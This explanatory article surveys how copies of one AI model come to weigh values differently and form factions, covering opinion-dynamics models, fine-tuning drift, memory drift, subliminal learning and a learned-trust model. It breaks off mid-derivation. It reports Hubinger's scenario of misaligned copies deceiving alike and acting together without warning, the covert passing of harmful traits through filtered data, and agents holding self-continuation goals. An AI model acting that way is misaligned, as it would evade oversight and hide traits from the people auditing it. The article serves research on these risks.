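# Divergent values and factions among interacting AI agents trained from similar starting points

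## Value weights, disagreement and factions: the basic ideas

Value divergence among AI agents occurs when agents that start from the same or nearly the same model come to weigh considerations such as safety, speed and honesty differently. An agent is an AI system that acts over many steps, with its own context (the text it works from), memory or parameters. Many current agents run on large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, and one model can power many agents at once. Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026) point out in *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations* that such agents increasingly interact with one another, including on online platforms and in recommendation systems. When agents interact, small differences between them can fade, persist or grow.

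A population is a set of agents that observe, message or learn from one another. A thousand copies of a model that never interact are not a population in this sense.

Value weights are numbers that represent how much an agent counts each consideration when considerations conflict. For an LLM, they describe its behaviour. The model has no entry for safety that an observer could look up, so the observer has to estimate that weight from the choices the agent makes when safety conflicts with something else.

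A faction is a subgroup whose members, over time, agree with or trust one another more than they do outsiders. A 60–40 split on a single vote is therefore not enough to establish a faction. The division of a whole population into two opposed camps is usually called polarization. Cau and colleagues distinguish it from consensus, where all agents share one view, and from fragmentation, where more than two clusters form.

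Values can diverge within a population of agents or between populations. Divergence within a population occurs if, for example, a company runs 100 agents that review code, and half come to favour shipping quickly while the other half favour more testing, and the split lasts. Divergence between populations occurs if two companies with no contact each run 100 copies of one agent, and every agent at one company settles on quick shipping while every agent at the other settles on more testing. A survey that pooled the answers would find an even split in both cases. In the second case, though, agents at the same company never disagree, so an inspector who visited only one company would miss the divergence.

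### How agents influence one another

The most familiar channel is the message. One agent's output becomes part of another agent's context and changes how the second agent behaves. This is in-context learning. The model's parameters stay the same, so the effect can disappear when the context is removed. In the simulation by Cau and colleagues, for example, each agent holds an opinion from 0 to 6 on whether a ship with all its parts replaced is still the same ship. A neighbour argues for its position, and the listening agent replies that it accepts, rejects or ignores the argument. Accepting moves the listener's score one point towards the neighbour's, and rejecting moves it one point away.

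Shared memory lets agents pass on information without addressing each other directly. They write to a common notes file, database or code repository, and other agents read it later, including agents that did not exist when the note was written. A judgement such as "we skip the slow tests on Fridays" can therefore remain after every context in which someone might have questioned it is gone.

Agents can also learn from each other through training. If a developer fine-tunes a model (trains it further) on text that another model produced, the training can change its parameters so that it picks up the other model's habits. This is slower than learning through messages, but the effect lasts much longer because every later copy of the fine-tuned model inherits the change.

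The remaining channel is reward that depends on what other agents do. Two agents that score points only when they pick the same file format have a reason to converge, even if they never communicate. Agents that compete for one free processor have a reason to behave differently from each other. The task can therefore make agents' behavior more similar or more different, whatever they would have preferred alone.

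### Two agents that almost agree

An example with two agents and two values can illustrate how much value weights must differ to produce disagreement. Agent A gives safety a weight of 0.52 and speed a weight of 0.48, and Agent B has the reverse. An issue is a pair of numbers for the gain or loss on safety and on speed if a proposal goes ahead. Each agent multiplies these numbers by its weights, adds the results, and approves the proposal if the sum is positive.

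Vicente, Martins and Caticha (2008), in *Opinion Dynamics of Learning Agents*, use the same rule for agents with any number of values. If $J_a$ and $J_b$ are the two agents' weight vectors, and issues come evenly from all directions, then

$$P(\text{disagree}) = \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\left(\frac{J_a\cdot J_b}{|J_a|\,|J_b|}\right).$$

The chance of disagreement is the angle between the two vectors divided by 180 degrees. For A and B the angle is 4.6 degrees, so they disagree on about 2.5% of issues. Half of all proposals help both values or hurt both, and A and B agree on those. They disagree on about 5% of the proposals that trade one value against the other.

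The issue (1, −1) is a proposal that gains one unit of safety and loses one unit of speed. A's sum is 0.52 − 0.48 = +0.04, so A approves, while B's sum is 0.48 − 0.52 = −0.04, so B refuses. The agents disagree whenever the loss on speed is between about 92% and 108% of the gain on safety, whatever the size of the gain. Both approve (1, −0.9), for example, and both refuse (1, −1.1).

So the rate of disagreement depends heavily on how the issues are chosen. If simple software settled the easy cases and passed on only those where the loss is between 90% and 110% of the gain, spread evenly over that range, the same two agents would disagree about 80% of the time. A developer who tests on everyday requests and an operator who sees only the hard cases could correctly report disagreement rates of 2.5% and 80% for the same pair of agents.

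Vicente and colleagues treat the size of the sum as the strength of the agent's belief. On (1, −1), both agents are nearly indifferent, with sums of 0.04 in size, while on (1, 1), where a proposal helps both values, each sum is a full 1. Someone who sees only "yes" and "no" cannot tell a weak disagreement from a strong one. An LLM is more than a weighted sum, and its answers shift with wording and context, but the arithmetic suggests that a small difference in weights can leave most test answers unchanged and still reverse a few.

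### Models of social influence

What happens to such a difference once the agents start to influence each other? Social psychologists and statisticians worked on the human version of this question for decades, and their models remain the natural starting point. The oldest still in wide use goes back to the psychologist French in 1956 and the statistician DeGroot in 1974. Each agent repeatedly replaces its opinion by a weighted average of everyone's opinions, its own included:

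$$x_i(t+1) = \sum_j a_{ij}\,x_j(t).$$

Here $x_i(t)$ is agent $i$'s opinion in round $t$, and $a_{ij}$ is the share of influence that agent $i$ grants to agent $j$. The shares are never negative and add up to 1. DeGroot averaging predicts consensus on a connected network. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (Proskurnikov and Tempo, 2017) shows that if every agent keeps some weight on itself, the group reaches consensus from every starting point if and only if at least one agent's influence reaches all the others, directly or through a chain. Without self-weight, two agents that each copy the other would swap opinions forever.

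Agents can reach a consensus without having equal influence on it. Suppose three agents are connected in a chain, and each repeatedly updates its opinion to the unweighted average of its own and its neighbours' opinions. The middle agent's starting opinion then makes up 3/7 of the final consensus, and each end agent's makes up 2/7.

Let the opinion be the weight on safety, 0.52 for A and 0.48 for B, and let each agent give the other a tenth of its attention. The gap of 0.04 shrinks by a fifth every round. After ten rounds it is about 0.004, and the agents disagree on roughly 0.3% of issues drawn from all directions instead of 2.5%. (They still split on the exactly even trade-off, because their weights approach the midpoint from opposite sides.)

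Abelson studied a continuous-time version of the averaging model in 1964. He saw that nearly every model of this kind ended in universal agreement, while real communities often stay divided, and asked "what on earth one must assume in order to generate the bimodal outcome", meaning two lasting camps. One answer is that some agents never change their opinions. If two such agents hold different opinions and a third listens to both equally, the third settles halfway between them and the group never agrees.

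Friedkin and Johnsen made stubbornness a matter of degree. In the notation of Hegselmann and Krause, in *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence Models, Analysis, and Simulation* (2002), agent $i$ keeps a weight $g_i$ on its starting view and leaves the rest open to influence:

$$x_i(t+1) = g_i\,x_i(0) + (1-g_i)\sum_j a_{ij}\,x_j(t).$$

The model predicts stable partial disagreement. If enough influence flows through the group, consensus occurs only when all the agents with a positive $g_i$ agreed at the start. Hegselmann and Krause repeat an example in which four agents start at 25, 25, 75 and 85 and end at 60, 60, 75 and 75. Under plain averaging with the same influence shares, all four would have ended at 75, the position of the one agent the others don't influence. Proskurnikov and Tempo note that experimenters have validated the model on small and medium-sized groups of people.

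Suppose A and B each keep a tenth of their weight on their own starting view and otherwise listen as before. The gap between them then stops shrinking at about 0.014, roughly a third of its initial size. Something similar plausibly happens with LLM agents, because a conversation doesn't change their parameters, and an agent that rereads its original instructions at every step is reminded of its starting view.

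Hegselmann and Krause's own proposal drops the fixed influence shares. An agent averages only the opinions that lie within a distance $\varepsilon$ of its own, and ignores the rest:

$$x_i(t+1) = \frac{1}{|I_i(t)|}\sum_{j\in I_i(t)} x_j(t), \qquad I_i(t)=\{\,j : |x_i(t)-x_j(t)|\le\varepsilon\,\}.$$

This is the bounded confidence model, which predicts that separate clusters survive when confidence is narrow. Three simulations started from the same 625 opinions, scattered at random between 0 and 1, and ran the rule at different confidence levels. With $\varepsilon$ = 0.01, 38 distinct opinions remained. With 0.15 there were two camps, and with 0.25 everyone agreed. Every run settled in fewer than 15 rounds. A further 50 runs at each of 40 confidence levels from 0.01 to 0.4, with fresh random starts, showed the same progression from many opinions to two camps to one as the confidence level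 rose.

The two camps form even though the model includes no hostility between agents and no preference for factions. Agents at the extremes have neighbours on only one side, so they move inwards. They bunch up as they go, and the bunches attract agents from the thinner areas around them, including some from the middle. Eventually the middle empties and a gap wider than $\varepsilon$ opens. Agents on opposite sides then no longer influence each other, and Hegselmann and Krause prove that such a split is permanent when all agents have the same confidence range.

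Axelrod, a political scientist, took culture instead of a single opinion as the thing that spreads. In Axelrod (1995), a working paper that preceded the published model of 1997, each agent sits at a fixed site and has a list of features, such as language or style of dress, each with several possible traits. Lanchier (2012), in *The Axelrod model for the dissemination of culture revisited*, states the rule formally. There are $F$ features with $q$ possible traits each. Pick an agent $x$ and one of its neighbours $y$ at random. They interact with probability

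$$P(x,y) = \frac{\text{number of features on which } x \text{ and } y \text{ agree}}{F},$$

and if they do, $x$ copies one of the traits on which they differ. Two neighbours that share four features out of five interact four times in five, and the interaction makes them identical. Two neighbours that share nothing never interact. This is homophily, a preference for listening to similar agents, in its purest form. As *Axelrod's model of dissemination of culture*, an analysis of the process as a Markov chain, explains, change stops only when every pair of neighbours is either identical or completely different. The model's prediction is thus agreement nearby and difference across the whole.

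How much difference survives depends on the variety at the start. *Binary and Multivariate Stochastic Models of Consensus Formation* describes a threshold number of traits on a square grid, below which one culture takes over and above which many cultures persist and stop changing. Lanchier proved parts of this result for agents on a line. With two features and two traits, the chance that any two agents on an infinite line still differ falls to zero. With sufficiently more traits than features, the number of surviving cultural regions grows in proportion to the population. For example, with two features and four traits, the average region contains at most about 2.7 agents.

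Most of the best-known examples of division in these models begin with agents whose views are widely scattered, but copies of one AI system begin close together. If every safety weight in a population lies between 0.48 and 0.52, and agents listen to anyone within 0.05, bounded confidence produces full consensus in a single round. Axelrod's agents behave similarly when they start with most of their features in common. Averaging, with or without an anchor to the starting view, never moves an opinion outside the initial range. For similar agents, the classical models therefore mostly predict that differences fade or, with an anchor, persist at a reduced size. They include no mechanism that turns small differences into large ones.

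### Learning from answers instead of weights

Such a mechanism does appear when agents see each other's answers but not the weights behind them. Vicente and colleagues placed agents on a ring, each with a hidden weight vector and the yes-or-no rule from the two-agent example. When an agent hears a neighbour's answer on an issue, it shifts its own weights toward giving that answer. It shifts by a full step after a disagreement and by a fraction $\delta$ of a step after an agreement, so $\delta$ measures how far agents treat agreement as confirmation.

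With a single issue and $\delta$ = 0, agents learn only from disagreement, and the ring slowly reaches consensus. When $\delta$ is above zero, agents also learn from agreement, so the convictions of those surrounded by like-minded neighbours strengthen in proportion to time. Only the agents on the border between two blocks waver. The borders eventually almost stop moving, leaving extreme factions on either side. This occurred with $\delta$ as low as 0.1 in runs with 100 agents, even though every update moved an agent towards its neighbour's answer.

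In this model, the number of issues strongly affected whether the population split into factions. In runs with 10,000 agents and $\delta$ = 0.01, clear factions formed when the agents debated few issues. As the number of issues rose towards 1,000, extremism weakened and opinions stayed moderate.

The result does not transfer directly to copies of one model. The agents began with random weight vectors. In 100 or 200 dimensions, such vectors are nearly at right angles to each other, so a typical pair of agents disagreed on about half of all issues from the start. Vicente and colleagues also fixed in advance which agents listen to which. In later models, agents learn whom to trust as well as what to think.

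### Do copies share their goals?

Before populations of LLM agents were common, people concerned with AI safety argued about how similar AI systems would be to each other during takeoff, the period in which AI systems become dramatically more powerful than they are today. The AI safety textbook by CeSIA, a French centre, calls this similarity homogeneity and lists it among the factors for analysing takeoff, along with speed, continuity and the concentration of power.

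In *Homogeneity vs. heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios* (2020), the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger argued that we should expect advanced AI systems to be alike. Training such a system costs far more than running it, so a developer that has trained one can afford to run many copies. Most other organisations will find it cheaper to buy or license that system than to build a rival. Those that do build one will copy the training method that worked, because a failed training run is expensive. Developers will also use the first system to help make its successors, or fine-tune it into them, so the successors will inherit its character.

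Hubinger concluded that the systems in use at any one time would probably all be about equally aligned (pursuing what people intend) or all about equally misaligned. The outcome would then depend almost entirely on whether the first system was aligned. A war in which people and aligned systems fought misaligned ones would be unlikely. The systems could easily cooperate, which lowers the risk of conflict between them. But if they were all deceptive in the same way, they could wait and act together, and people would get no early warning from a single system defecting first.

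A commenter under the post agreed that the learning algorithms would be similar but denied that alignment would follow. Different users fine-tune for different tasks, and the commenter thought alignment depends a good deal on that fine-tuning. Humans are also built similarly and still fail to coordinate. Even identical systems can conflict if their preferences are indexical, meaning that they refer to whoever holds them. For example, two copies instructed to "keep your own job running" have identically worded goals, but they conflict if the machine can run only one job.

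Hubinger replied that fine-tuning a sufficiently general system mostly directs it to a task without changing its underlying aims. He added that similar training processes would tend to produce similar flawed aims, and that copies could probably cooperate even over indexical preferences. Whether copies share goals therefore depends largely on whether further training only gives a capable model a task or also changes what it treats as important. If it does change what the model treats as important, copies can develop different goals while still looking like one product.

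Both sides were making forecasts, with GPT-3 as the working example, and neither had experiments on populations of agents to cite. Their positions also conflict less than they seem to. Agents A and B, with weights of 0.52 and 0.48, would count as about equally aligned on any ordinary test, yet they would oppose each other on every even trade-off between safety and speed. Hubinger's argument is strongest for systems as they leave training. Messages, shared notes and task-specific rewards influence them afterwards, and experiments are needed to determine how far these can shift an agent's value weights.

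## How copies of one model come to weigh values differently

Two copies of a model with the same parameters and context are equally likely to give any particular answer. Their answers can still differ because an LLM picks its words at random according to their probabilities, but the difference lasts only if something stores it. Training can store it in the parameters, and a memory file or a long conversation can store it in the context.

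### Further training

Developers usually turn a raw language model into an assistant in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference optimization, it learns from pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked the values that models expressed during both stages.

The 550 questions covered 11 topics and came from a collection of prompts written by people in 75 countries. Each calls for a judgement, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" The model answered each question five times. GPT-4o then estimated how likely each answer was to support, oppose or stay neutral on the topic, and a manual check of 100 answers agreed with it 92% of the time. Averaging these estimates over a topic gives the shares of support, opposition and neutrality, which add up to 1.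 The drift on a stance is the change in its share over a training stage.

The researchers fine-tuned four base models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on two popular datasets. WildChat contains real conversations between people and a chatbot, while Alpaca contains machine-written instructions and answers. On immigration, WildChat raised the smallest Llama model's share of neutral answers by 0.38, and the change was nearly complete after 9% of the training. Alpaca raised that share by only 0.01 but raised the share of supportive answers by 0.15. About 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca ones were supportive, which matches these shifts. The datasets' makers wanted to teach models to follow instructions, not to hold views on immigration.

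Preference optimization on two standard datasets changed much less, though some shifts were still sizeable. One method, SimPO, raised the supportive share on climate change by 0.27 and on immigration by 0.18. Bhatia and colleagues suspected that the effect was limited because the better and worse answers in a pair usually took the same position and differed in style or length. So they built 9,453 prompts, each with one supportive and one opposing answer. When they marked the supportive answers as better, a method called DPO raised support on immigration by 0.53. SimPO raised it by 0.15, and PPO, which penalizes the model for moving away from its starting point, did not raise it at all. When they marked the opposing answers as better, DPO moved the model only part of the way toward opposition.

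Two companies could therefore each train the same base model on ordinary data and end up with agents that answer the same question differently. It is less clear how far the agents' values would differ. WildChat's neutral answers come from a chatbot that tended to avoid taking sides, so part of the drift may be a change in how the model answers rather than in what it values. The experiment also starts from base models, so it doesn't test Hubinger's claim about fine-tuning finished, capable systems. The results do weaken the assumption that task data has no effect on a model's values.

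### Memory and conversation

Most copies in use today have identical parameters but differ in what they remember. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how recent memory systems add, rewrite and delete entries, and replace detailed records with summaries. Each rewrite can lose a qualifier. In the paper's example, a user says "I like mild spicy food". The memory later reads "likes spicy food", then "loves very spicy food", and the agent eventually suggests wings with ghost pepper, one of the hottest chillies.

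That case is invented, but it follows from how errors add up. If each rewrite adds an error of at most $\epsilon$, the total error after $T$ rewrites is at most $T\epsilon$. If the system returns to an untouched log of the original statements every $N$ rewrites, the error can build up for only $N$ steps, so the limit is about $N\epsilon$ plus whatever error the correction leaves behind. Random errors would partly cancel, so a mild preference becomes a strong one only if the rewrites tend to err in the same direction, as they do when they drop words like "mild" and "usually".

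Even an accurate memory can change what an agent does. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tests whether facts about a user's private life affect unrelated professional tasks. Its benchmark, MEMDRIFT, has 105 scenarios in seven fields, including healthcare, finance and law. In one, an agent merging a large product catalogue must choose between a "quick" and a "comprehensive" check. Its memory records that the user likes to skim novels. The other memories in the benchmark describe users who are thrifty, dislike clutter, take risks easily or prefer to act without asking anyone.

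Each model chose its settings with no memories, with neutral memories and with biased ones, five times per scenario. The researchers measured the share of critical settings that changed for the worse compared with the run without memories. Across eight models, that share was 0.38–0.83 with biased memories and 0.05–0.12 with neutral ones. The result held when three common memory systems selected what to store and retrieve. Those systems often kept the preference but dropped the context it came from, so the model received a remark about novels as a general instruction to be quick.

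These rates are a poor guide to everyday use, because an automated loop rewrote every scenario up to four times to make the drift as large as possible. Dabas and colleagues call the benchmark a worst-case stress test. They also tested whether the effect depended on the memory and the tool sharing words such as "quick". When they gave each scenario the memories written for a different one, with no shared terms, 85% of the effect remained in Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41% in GPT-5.4. A scan of 6,062 real tools flagged 608 as having the vulnerable kind of setting. The same stress test produced drift in 42 of 50 flagged tools and 3 of 50 unflagged ones.

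In the open model Llama 3.3 70B, the biased memories shifted the activations (the numbers the model computes as it reads) in the same direction as an explicit instruction to be hasty or thrifty. Shifting the activations back restored the correct setting in 49 of 66 cases. A prompt warning to ignore irrelevant memories reduced GPT-5.4's rate only from 0.50 to 0.33. A separate filter removed every biased memory from MEMDRIFT, but in 50 less clear-cut cases it also removed 39% of the memories the agent needed.

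Two copies with the same parameters can weigh speed, cost and caution differently because one works for an impatient user and the other for a careful one. An observer who estimated these weights from the copies' choices would get different numbers for each.

Conversation alone may be enough to make copies of one model start to diverge. In *Spontaneous Emergence of Agent Individuality Through Social Interactions in Large Language Model-Based Communities*, Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2024) placed ten agents running on the same model on a grid, with no assigned personalities and no initial memories. The agents moved around, exchanged messages with those nearby and kept summaries of what had happened. Their behaviour and their answers to a personality questionnaire came to differ, even though nobody had given them different instructions, and groups of neighbours began to share hashtags and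 invented details. The simulation was early and small, it used a model that is weak by today's standards, and a personality questionnaire is a poor measure of how an agent would resolve a conflict between values.

### Subliminal learning

People can read the memories and conversations of copies, but copies can also pass on traits through data in which a reader would find no sign of them. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the procedure. Researchers give a model (the teacher) a trait, for example with a hidden instruction to love cats. They collect its answers to unrelated requests, such as continuing a list of numbers, and fine-tune a second model (the student) on those answers. When they ask the student about animals, it names cats more often than before.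 Filtering the data for any mention of the trait does not prevent this. The effect also occurs with computer code and written reasoning, and it can pass on harmful traits.

Shared parameters at the start explain why it can happen. Call the starting parameters $\theta_0$, and suppose that acquiring the trait moved the teacher a small distance $\Delta_T$ away from them. On unrelated inputs, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta_T$, where the matrix $J$ describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the parameters. A student that takes one training step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared difference moves by

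$$\Delta_S = \eta\,J^\top J\,\Delta_T, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta_T\cdot\Delta_S = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta_T\rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

The student's step therefore points partly in the teacher's direction, or at worst at right angles to it. If the teacher's move improved its score on the trait, the student's small step won't worsen the student's score, whatever the inputs were about. The derivation needs the same $J$ for both models, and *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) likewise relies on models with identical parameters responding identically to small changes. If the models start from different parameters, the student's step could point away from the teacher's.

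The guarantee covers one small step, but real training takes thousands of steps. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that later steps can lose the alignment once the teacher has moved far from the start. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested this in a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, with ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher learned the digits. The student started from the same parameters and learned only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of pure noise.

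Over 100 runs, the student then recognized 55% of real digits on average, where guessing would give about 10%. Its training steps moved slightly in the direction that improves digit recognition 78% of the time, with an average cosine of 0.0075 (1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle). When the researchers removed that component from each step, the student still matched the extra outputs just as well, but its accuracy fell to 10%, so nearly all of the skill had come from this small bias repeated over most steps.

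*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) found a more specific mechanism in language models. The hidden instruction shifts the teacher's activations in a particular direction, much as the biased memories did in MEMDRIFT. Training on the teacher's numbers gives the student a similar permanent shift, and undoing that shift removed more than half of the acquired behaviour. The same direction usually means something else in another model, which would explain why transfer between different models is weak. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) supports the idea that accidental details of a model's parameters carry the signal. It found that adding the same random noise to the parameters of teacher and student made transfer stronger.

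Later work has complicated two parts of this account. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to low-rank fine-tuning, which trains a small add-on instead of all the parameters. But Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, obtained it when they trained every parameter of a small model called Pythia. To test how much of a shared origin the effect needs, they also trained students on numbers from teachers with a favourite animal, and counted the students that were more likely to name that animal than any student in a control group.

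| What teacher and student share (Pythia) | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| The same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Initial parameters, but not the order of the training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of the training data, but not initial parameters | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

A preference can pass from teacher to student without a shared origin, but a shared origin makes a large difference when the training data are lists of numbers. In another common form of training, the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its probabilities for each next word. Tang and colleagues found that a shared origin gave no consistent advantage in this form of training, and a preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. The teacher's probabilities include those for animal names, so the preference is less hidden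 than in a list of numbers. Most of the experiments used small models without assistant training, and the traits were favourite animals, trees and colours.

Traits can also survive a chain of students. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to prefer owls, then trained a fresh copy of the original model on numbers it generated. That copy's numbers were used to train the next copy, and so on for ten generations. The first teacher mentioned owls in every test answer, the first generation of students in 55.6%, and the tenth in 21.1%. The untreated model never mentioned owls in 300 answers. The researchers picked two of the three chains because their teachers produced plenty of usable numbers, so a typical chain might preserve the trait less well.

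Three papers from autumn 2026 describe more ways for traits to pass between models. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the student trains on its own outputs and never sees the teacher's text. A judge model with a hidden trait scores those outputs, and the trait can still reach the student because the judge slightly favours some outputs over others. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tracked 30 favourite colours and found that students often take on a related trait instead of the teacher's own, which a test for the original trait would miss. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) extends the effect beyond text-only models and offers a way to detect acquired traits from the change in the student's parameters, without access to the data that caused it.

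### Spreading a deviation or erasing it

A shared origin makes traits easier to pass between agents, which can spread a divergence as well as correct it. Suppose one agent out of 100 copies has come to value speed more than the others do. If the other 99 train on its outputs, then by the argument above the training pulls them towards its new position, even when a filter removes every remark about speed. The same effect brings the drifted agent back if it trains on the outputs of the 99. The outcome depends on whose outputs become training data, much as the final opinion in DeGroot's averaging model depends on the influence shares.

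Regularly training a company's copies on a single lead agent's outputs would make them more alike. But if two companies each did this with their own lead agent, their copies could grow apart, because each lead agent's quirks would spread only within its own company. This is an inference from experiments with one teacher at a time. Vo and colleagues note that nobody yet knows whether hidden traits dilute, interfere with or reinforce one another when a model learns from many sources.

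### Learning during deployment

Safety tests usually examine a model before release and assume that users will get the same system that was tested. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, explain why systems that keep learning break this assumption. They describe a system's output as depending on the request and on an internal state, which includes the conversation, stored memories and parameters. This state stays fixed in a frozen system, but every exchange can change it in a learning system, so copies that serve different users diverge. An agent's output also influences what its user asks next, which can change the agent's state further.

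Pacchiardi and colleagues write that chatbots and agents already learn widely through long contexts, memory features and files of reusable skills. Some research systems go further, such as Memory-R1, which uses reinforcement learning to train agents to decide when to add, update or delete a memory. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe parameter changes after release as a subject of active research, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* stated in January 2026 that such changes had not reached frontier models at scale. For now, then, most differences between deployed copies of one model are in text that someone could read, correct or delete.

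Parameter changes would be harder to undo, because there is no reliable way to remove one learned pattern from a network. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative gives the example of a coding assistant that updates itself based on user satisfaction. Users sometimes object when it refuses a request, and most of them have a legitimate reason. The assistant learns that giving way after an objection usually pleases people, so over thousands of conversations it refuses less, even though nobody has attacked it. Its original test results were accurate at the time but no longer describe how it behaves.

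Retesting after each change would mean a thousand tests a day for a thousand copies that each learn something daily, and the systems could also learn from the tests. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose letting a system learn in a simulated environment before release to map the behaviours it can reach, then forecasting where each deployed copy is heading. They concede that forecasting may be hard for the same reasons as in other dynamical systems, where tiny differences can grow until prediction fails. If copies also learn from each other, whole groups would need auditing too.

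### Does an agent identify with its history or its parameters?

If copies can drift this far apart, they may not treat each other as the same agent. On one view, an agent identifies more with its history than with its parameters. Its memories, tasks and relationships with users distinguish it from other copies, and it refers to them when it explains a decision. Two copies with a year of separate work behind them would then be more like colleagues with the same education than like one agent in two places. Their shared parameters would be a weak reason to expect them to cooperate, particularly when each has the goal of keeping its own job running.

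The objection is that LLM agents have no settled view of what they are and follow whatever identity the context implies. An agent with a long personal memory talks like an individual because the memory reads like an individual's. If the same model is told that it is one of a thousand interchangeable workers, it may reason as one of them.

Existing experiments bear on this only indirectly. In Vo and colleagues' experiment, the tenth-generation student models mentioned owls in 21% of answers under the model's usual system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation). They never mentioned owls with an empty prompt, and did so in only 3 of 180 answers with a prompt that called them ChatGPT. Measurements of their activations still showed the trained shift in every case. Changing a few words of context had suppressed a preference that training had put into the parameters. This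 favours the objection, although a liking for owls is very different from a sense of self.

MEMDRIFT fits both views, since a memory file is both an agent's history and part of its context. To separate them, an experimenter would have to make the history conflict with the rest of the context, for example by keeping an agent's full history and changing only the sentence describing what it is. If the agent's choices stay the same, history matters more than the label, but if they change, whoever writes the prompt has considerable influence over which other agents it sees as being on its side.

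## A mathematical model of agents that learn opinions and trust together

An agent's allies can come from experience as well as from its prompt. The agent hears another one speak, finds that they agree or disagree, and adjusts its trust. The classical models of social influence mostly leave this out. Friedkin and Johnsen fix the influence shares in advance, and bounded-confidence models never change the rule for whom to ignore. A group of physicists around Nestor Caticha at the University of São Paulo has spent nearly two decades on models in which agents learn from each other's answers, and in the later models they also learn whom to trust. *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues, October 2026) presents the latest version, in which a population with random initial opinions splits into two hostile camps although no agent favours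 any group.

### From fixed neighbours to learned trust

Vicente and colleagues explain geometrically why the factions in their 2008 model weakened as the number of issues grew. Agents in a faction take the same positions on the same few issues, so their weight vectors turn towards the average of those issues, while the opposing faction's turn directly away from it. With $P$ unrelated issues, each message pulls the weights in a different direction, and the alignment with the average issue falls roughly as $1/\sqrt{P}$. Going from 4 issues to 400 therefore makes the alignment about ten times weaker. As issues are added, factions become more varied internally and take longer to form, but there is no critical number of issues at which they suddenly stop forming.

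*Agent-based Social Psychology* (2010) gave the weights a concrete meaning, using data supplied by the moral psychologist Jonathan Haidt. As Alves and Caticha (2021) explain in *Homo Entropicus, the emotional agent and societies of Neural Networks*, Haidt's theory had five moral foundations, so each agent had five weights, one for how important each foundation was to it. The vectors in this family of models can therefore represent value weights as well as opinions on a particular question.

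Pereira (2020), who appears as Alves in the later papers, points out in the doctoral thesis *Community formation in agent based models of societies* that many models of group formation produce groups only because the network has narrow bottlenecks. The groups disappear when agents have about as many contacts as people do. In the thesis's model, any agent can talk to any other, and each agent also learns how much to distrust each of the others. In an earlier version of the model, distrust determined whom an agent listened to, so pairs that kept disagreeing stopped talking, much as in bounded confidence models. In the thesis, such pairs keep talking, and an agent that distrusts a speaker can learn the opposite of what it hears.

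A 2021 conference abstract, *Modeling discrimination in societies of neural networks*, then added information that depends only on who is speaking, not on the issue. The 2026 model replaces that information with a simple group label.

### How one message changes the receiver

A population of $N$ agents discusses an agenda of $P$ yes-or-no issues. Each issue is a vector $x$ of $K$ numbers. Caticha and colleagues suggest thinking of it as an embedding, the list of numbers with which a language model represents a piece of text. Agent $I$ has a weight vector $w_I$, and its opinion is

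$$\sigma_I = \text{sign}(w_I\cdot x),$$

where +1 means yes and −1 means no. This is the rule that the two agents in the safety-and-speed example used.

Agent $I$ also keeps a distrust score $\mu_{J|I}$ for every other agent $J$. A positive score means $I$ expects $J$'s answers to be misleading, a negative score means it expects them to be informative, and zero means it has no expectation either way. Trust need not be mutual, so a population of 100 agents has 9,900 separate scores. A covariance matrix $C$ describes each agent's uncertainty about its weights, and a variance $V$ describes its uncertainty about each score.

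At every step the simulation picks one issue, one speaker $e$ and one receiver $r$ at random. The speaker states its opinion $\sigma_e$. Two numbers then determine how the receiver reacts:

$$h_w = \frac{\sigma_e\,(w_r\cdot x)}{\sqrt{1+x\cdot C_r x}}, \qquad h_\mu = \frac{\mu_{e|r}}{\sqrt{1+V_{e|r}}}.$$

$h_w$ is positive when the receiver agrees with the message, and $h_\mu$ is positive when it distrusts the speaker. Both are closer to zero when the receiver is less sure, because greater uncertainty makes the denominator larger.

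The derivation treats the receiver as a student and the speaker as a teacher on a bad telephone line. There is a correct answer, the speaker reports it, and the line sometimes flips it. The receiver's own view gives the stated answer a probability $\Phi(h_w)$ of being correct, and its distrust gives a probability $\Phi(h_\mu)$ of a flip. Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability and equals one half at zero. The receiver can hear $\sigma_e$ in two ways: the answer is correct and arrived intact, or it is wrong and the line flipped it. Adding the two probabilities gives

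$$Z = \Phi(h_w)\,[1-\Phi(h_\mu)] + [1-\Phi(h_w)]\,\Phi(h_\mu).$$

$Z$, which statisticians call the evidence, is the probability the receiver assigned to this message before hearing it. A low $Z$ means the message was a surprise, because a trusted speaker disagreed with the receiver or a distrusted one agreed.

The receiver then changes its weights and its distrust in the direction that would have made the message less surprising. With $g$ for the density of the normal distribution (the bell curve), the two update factors are

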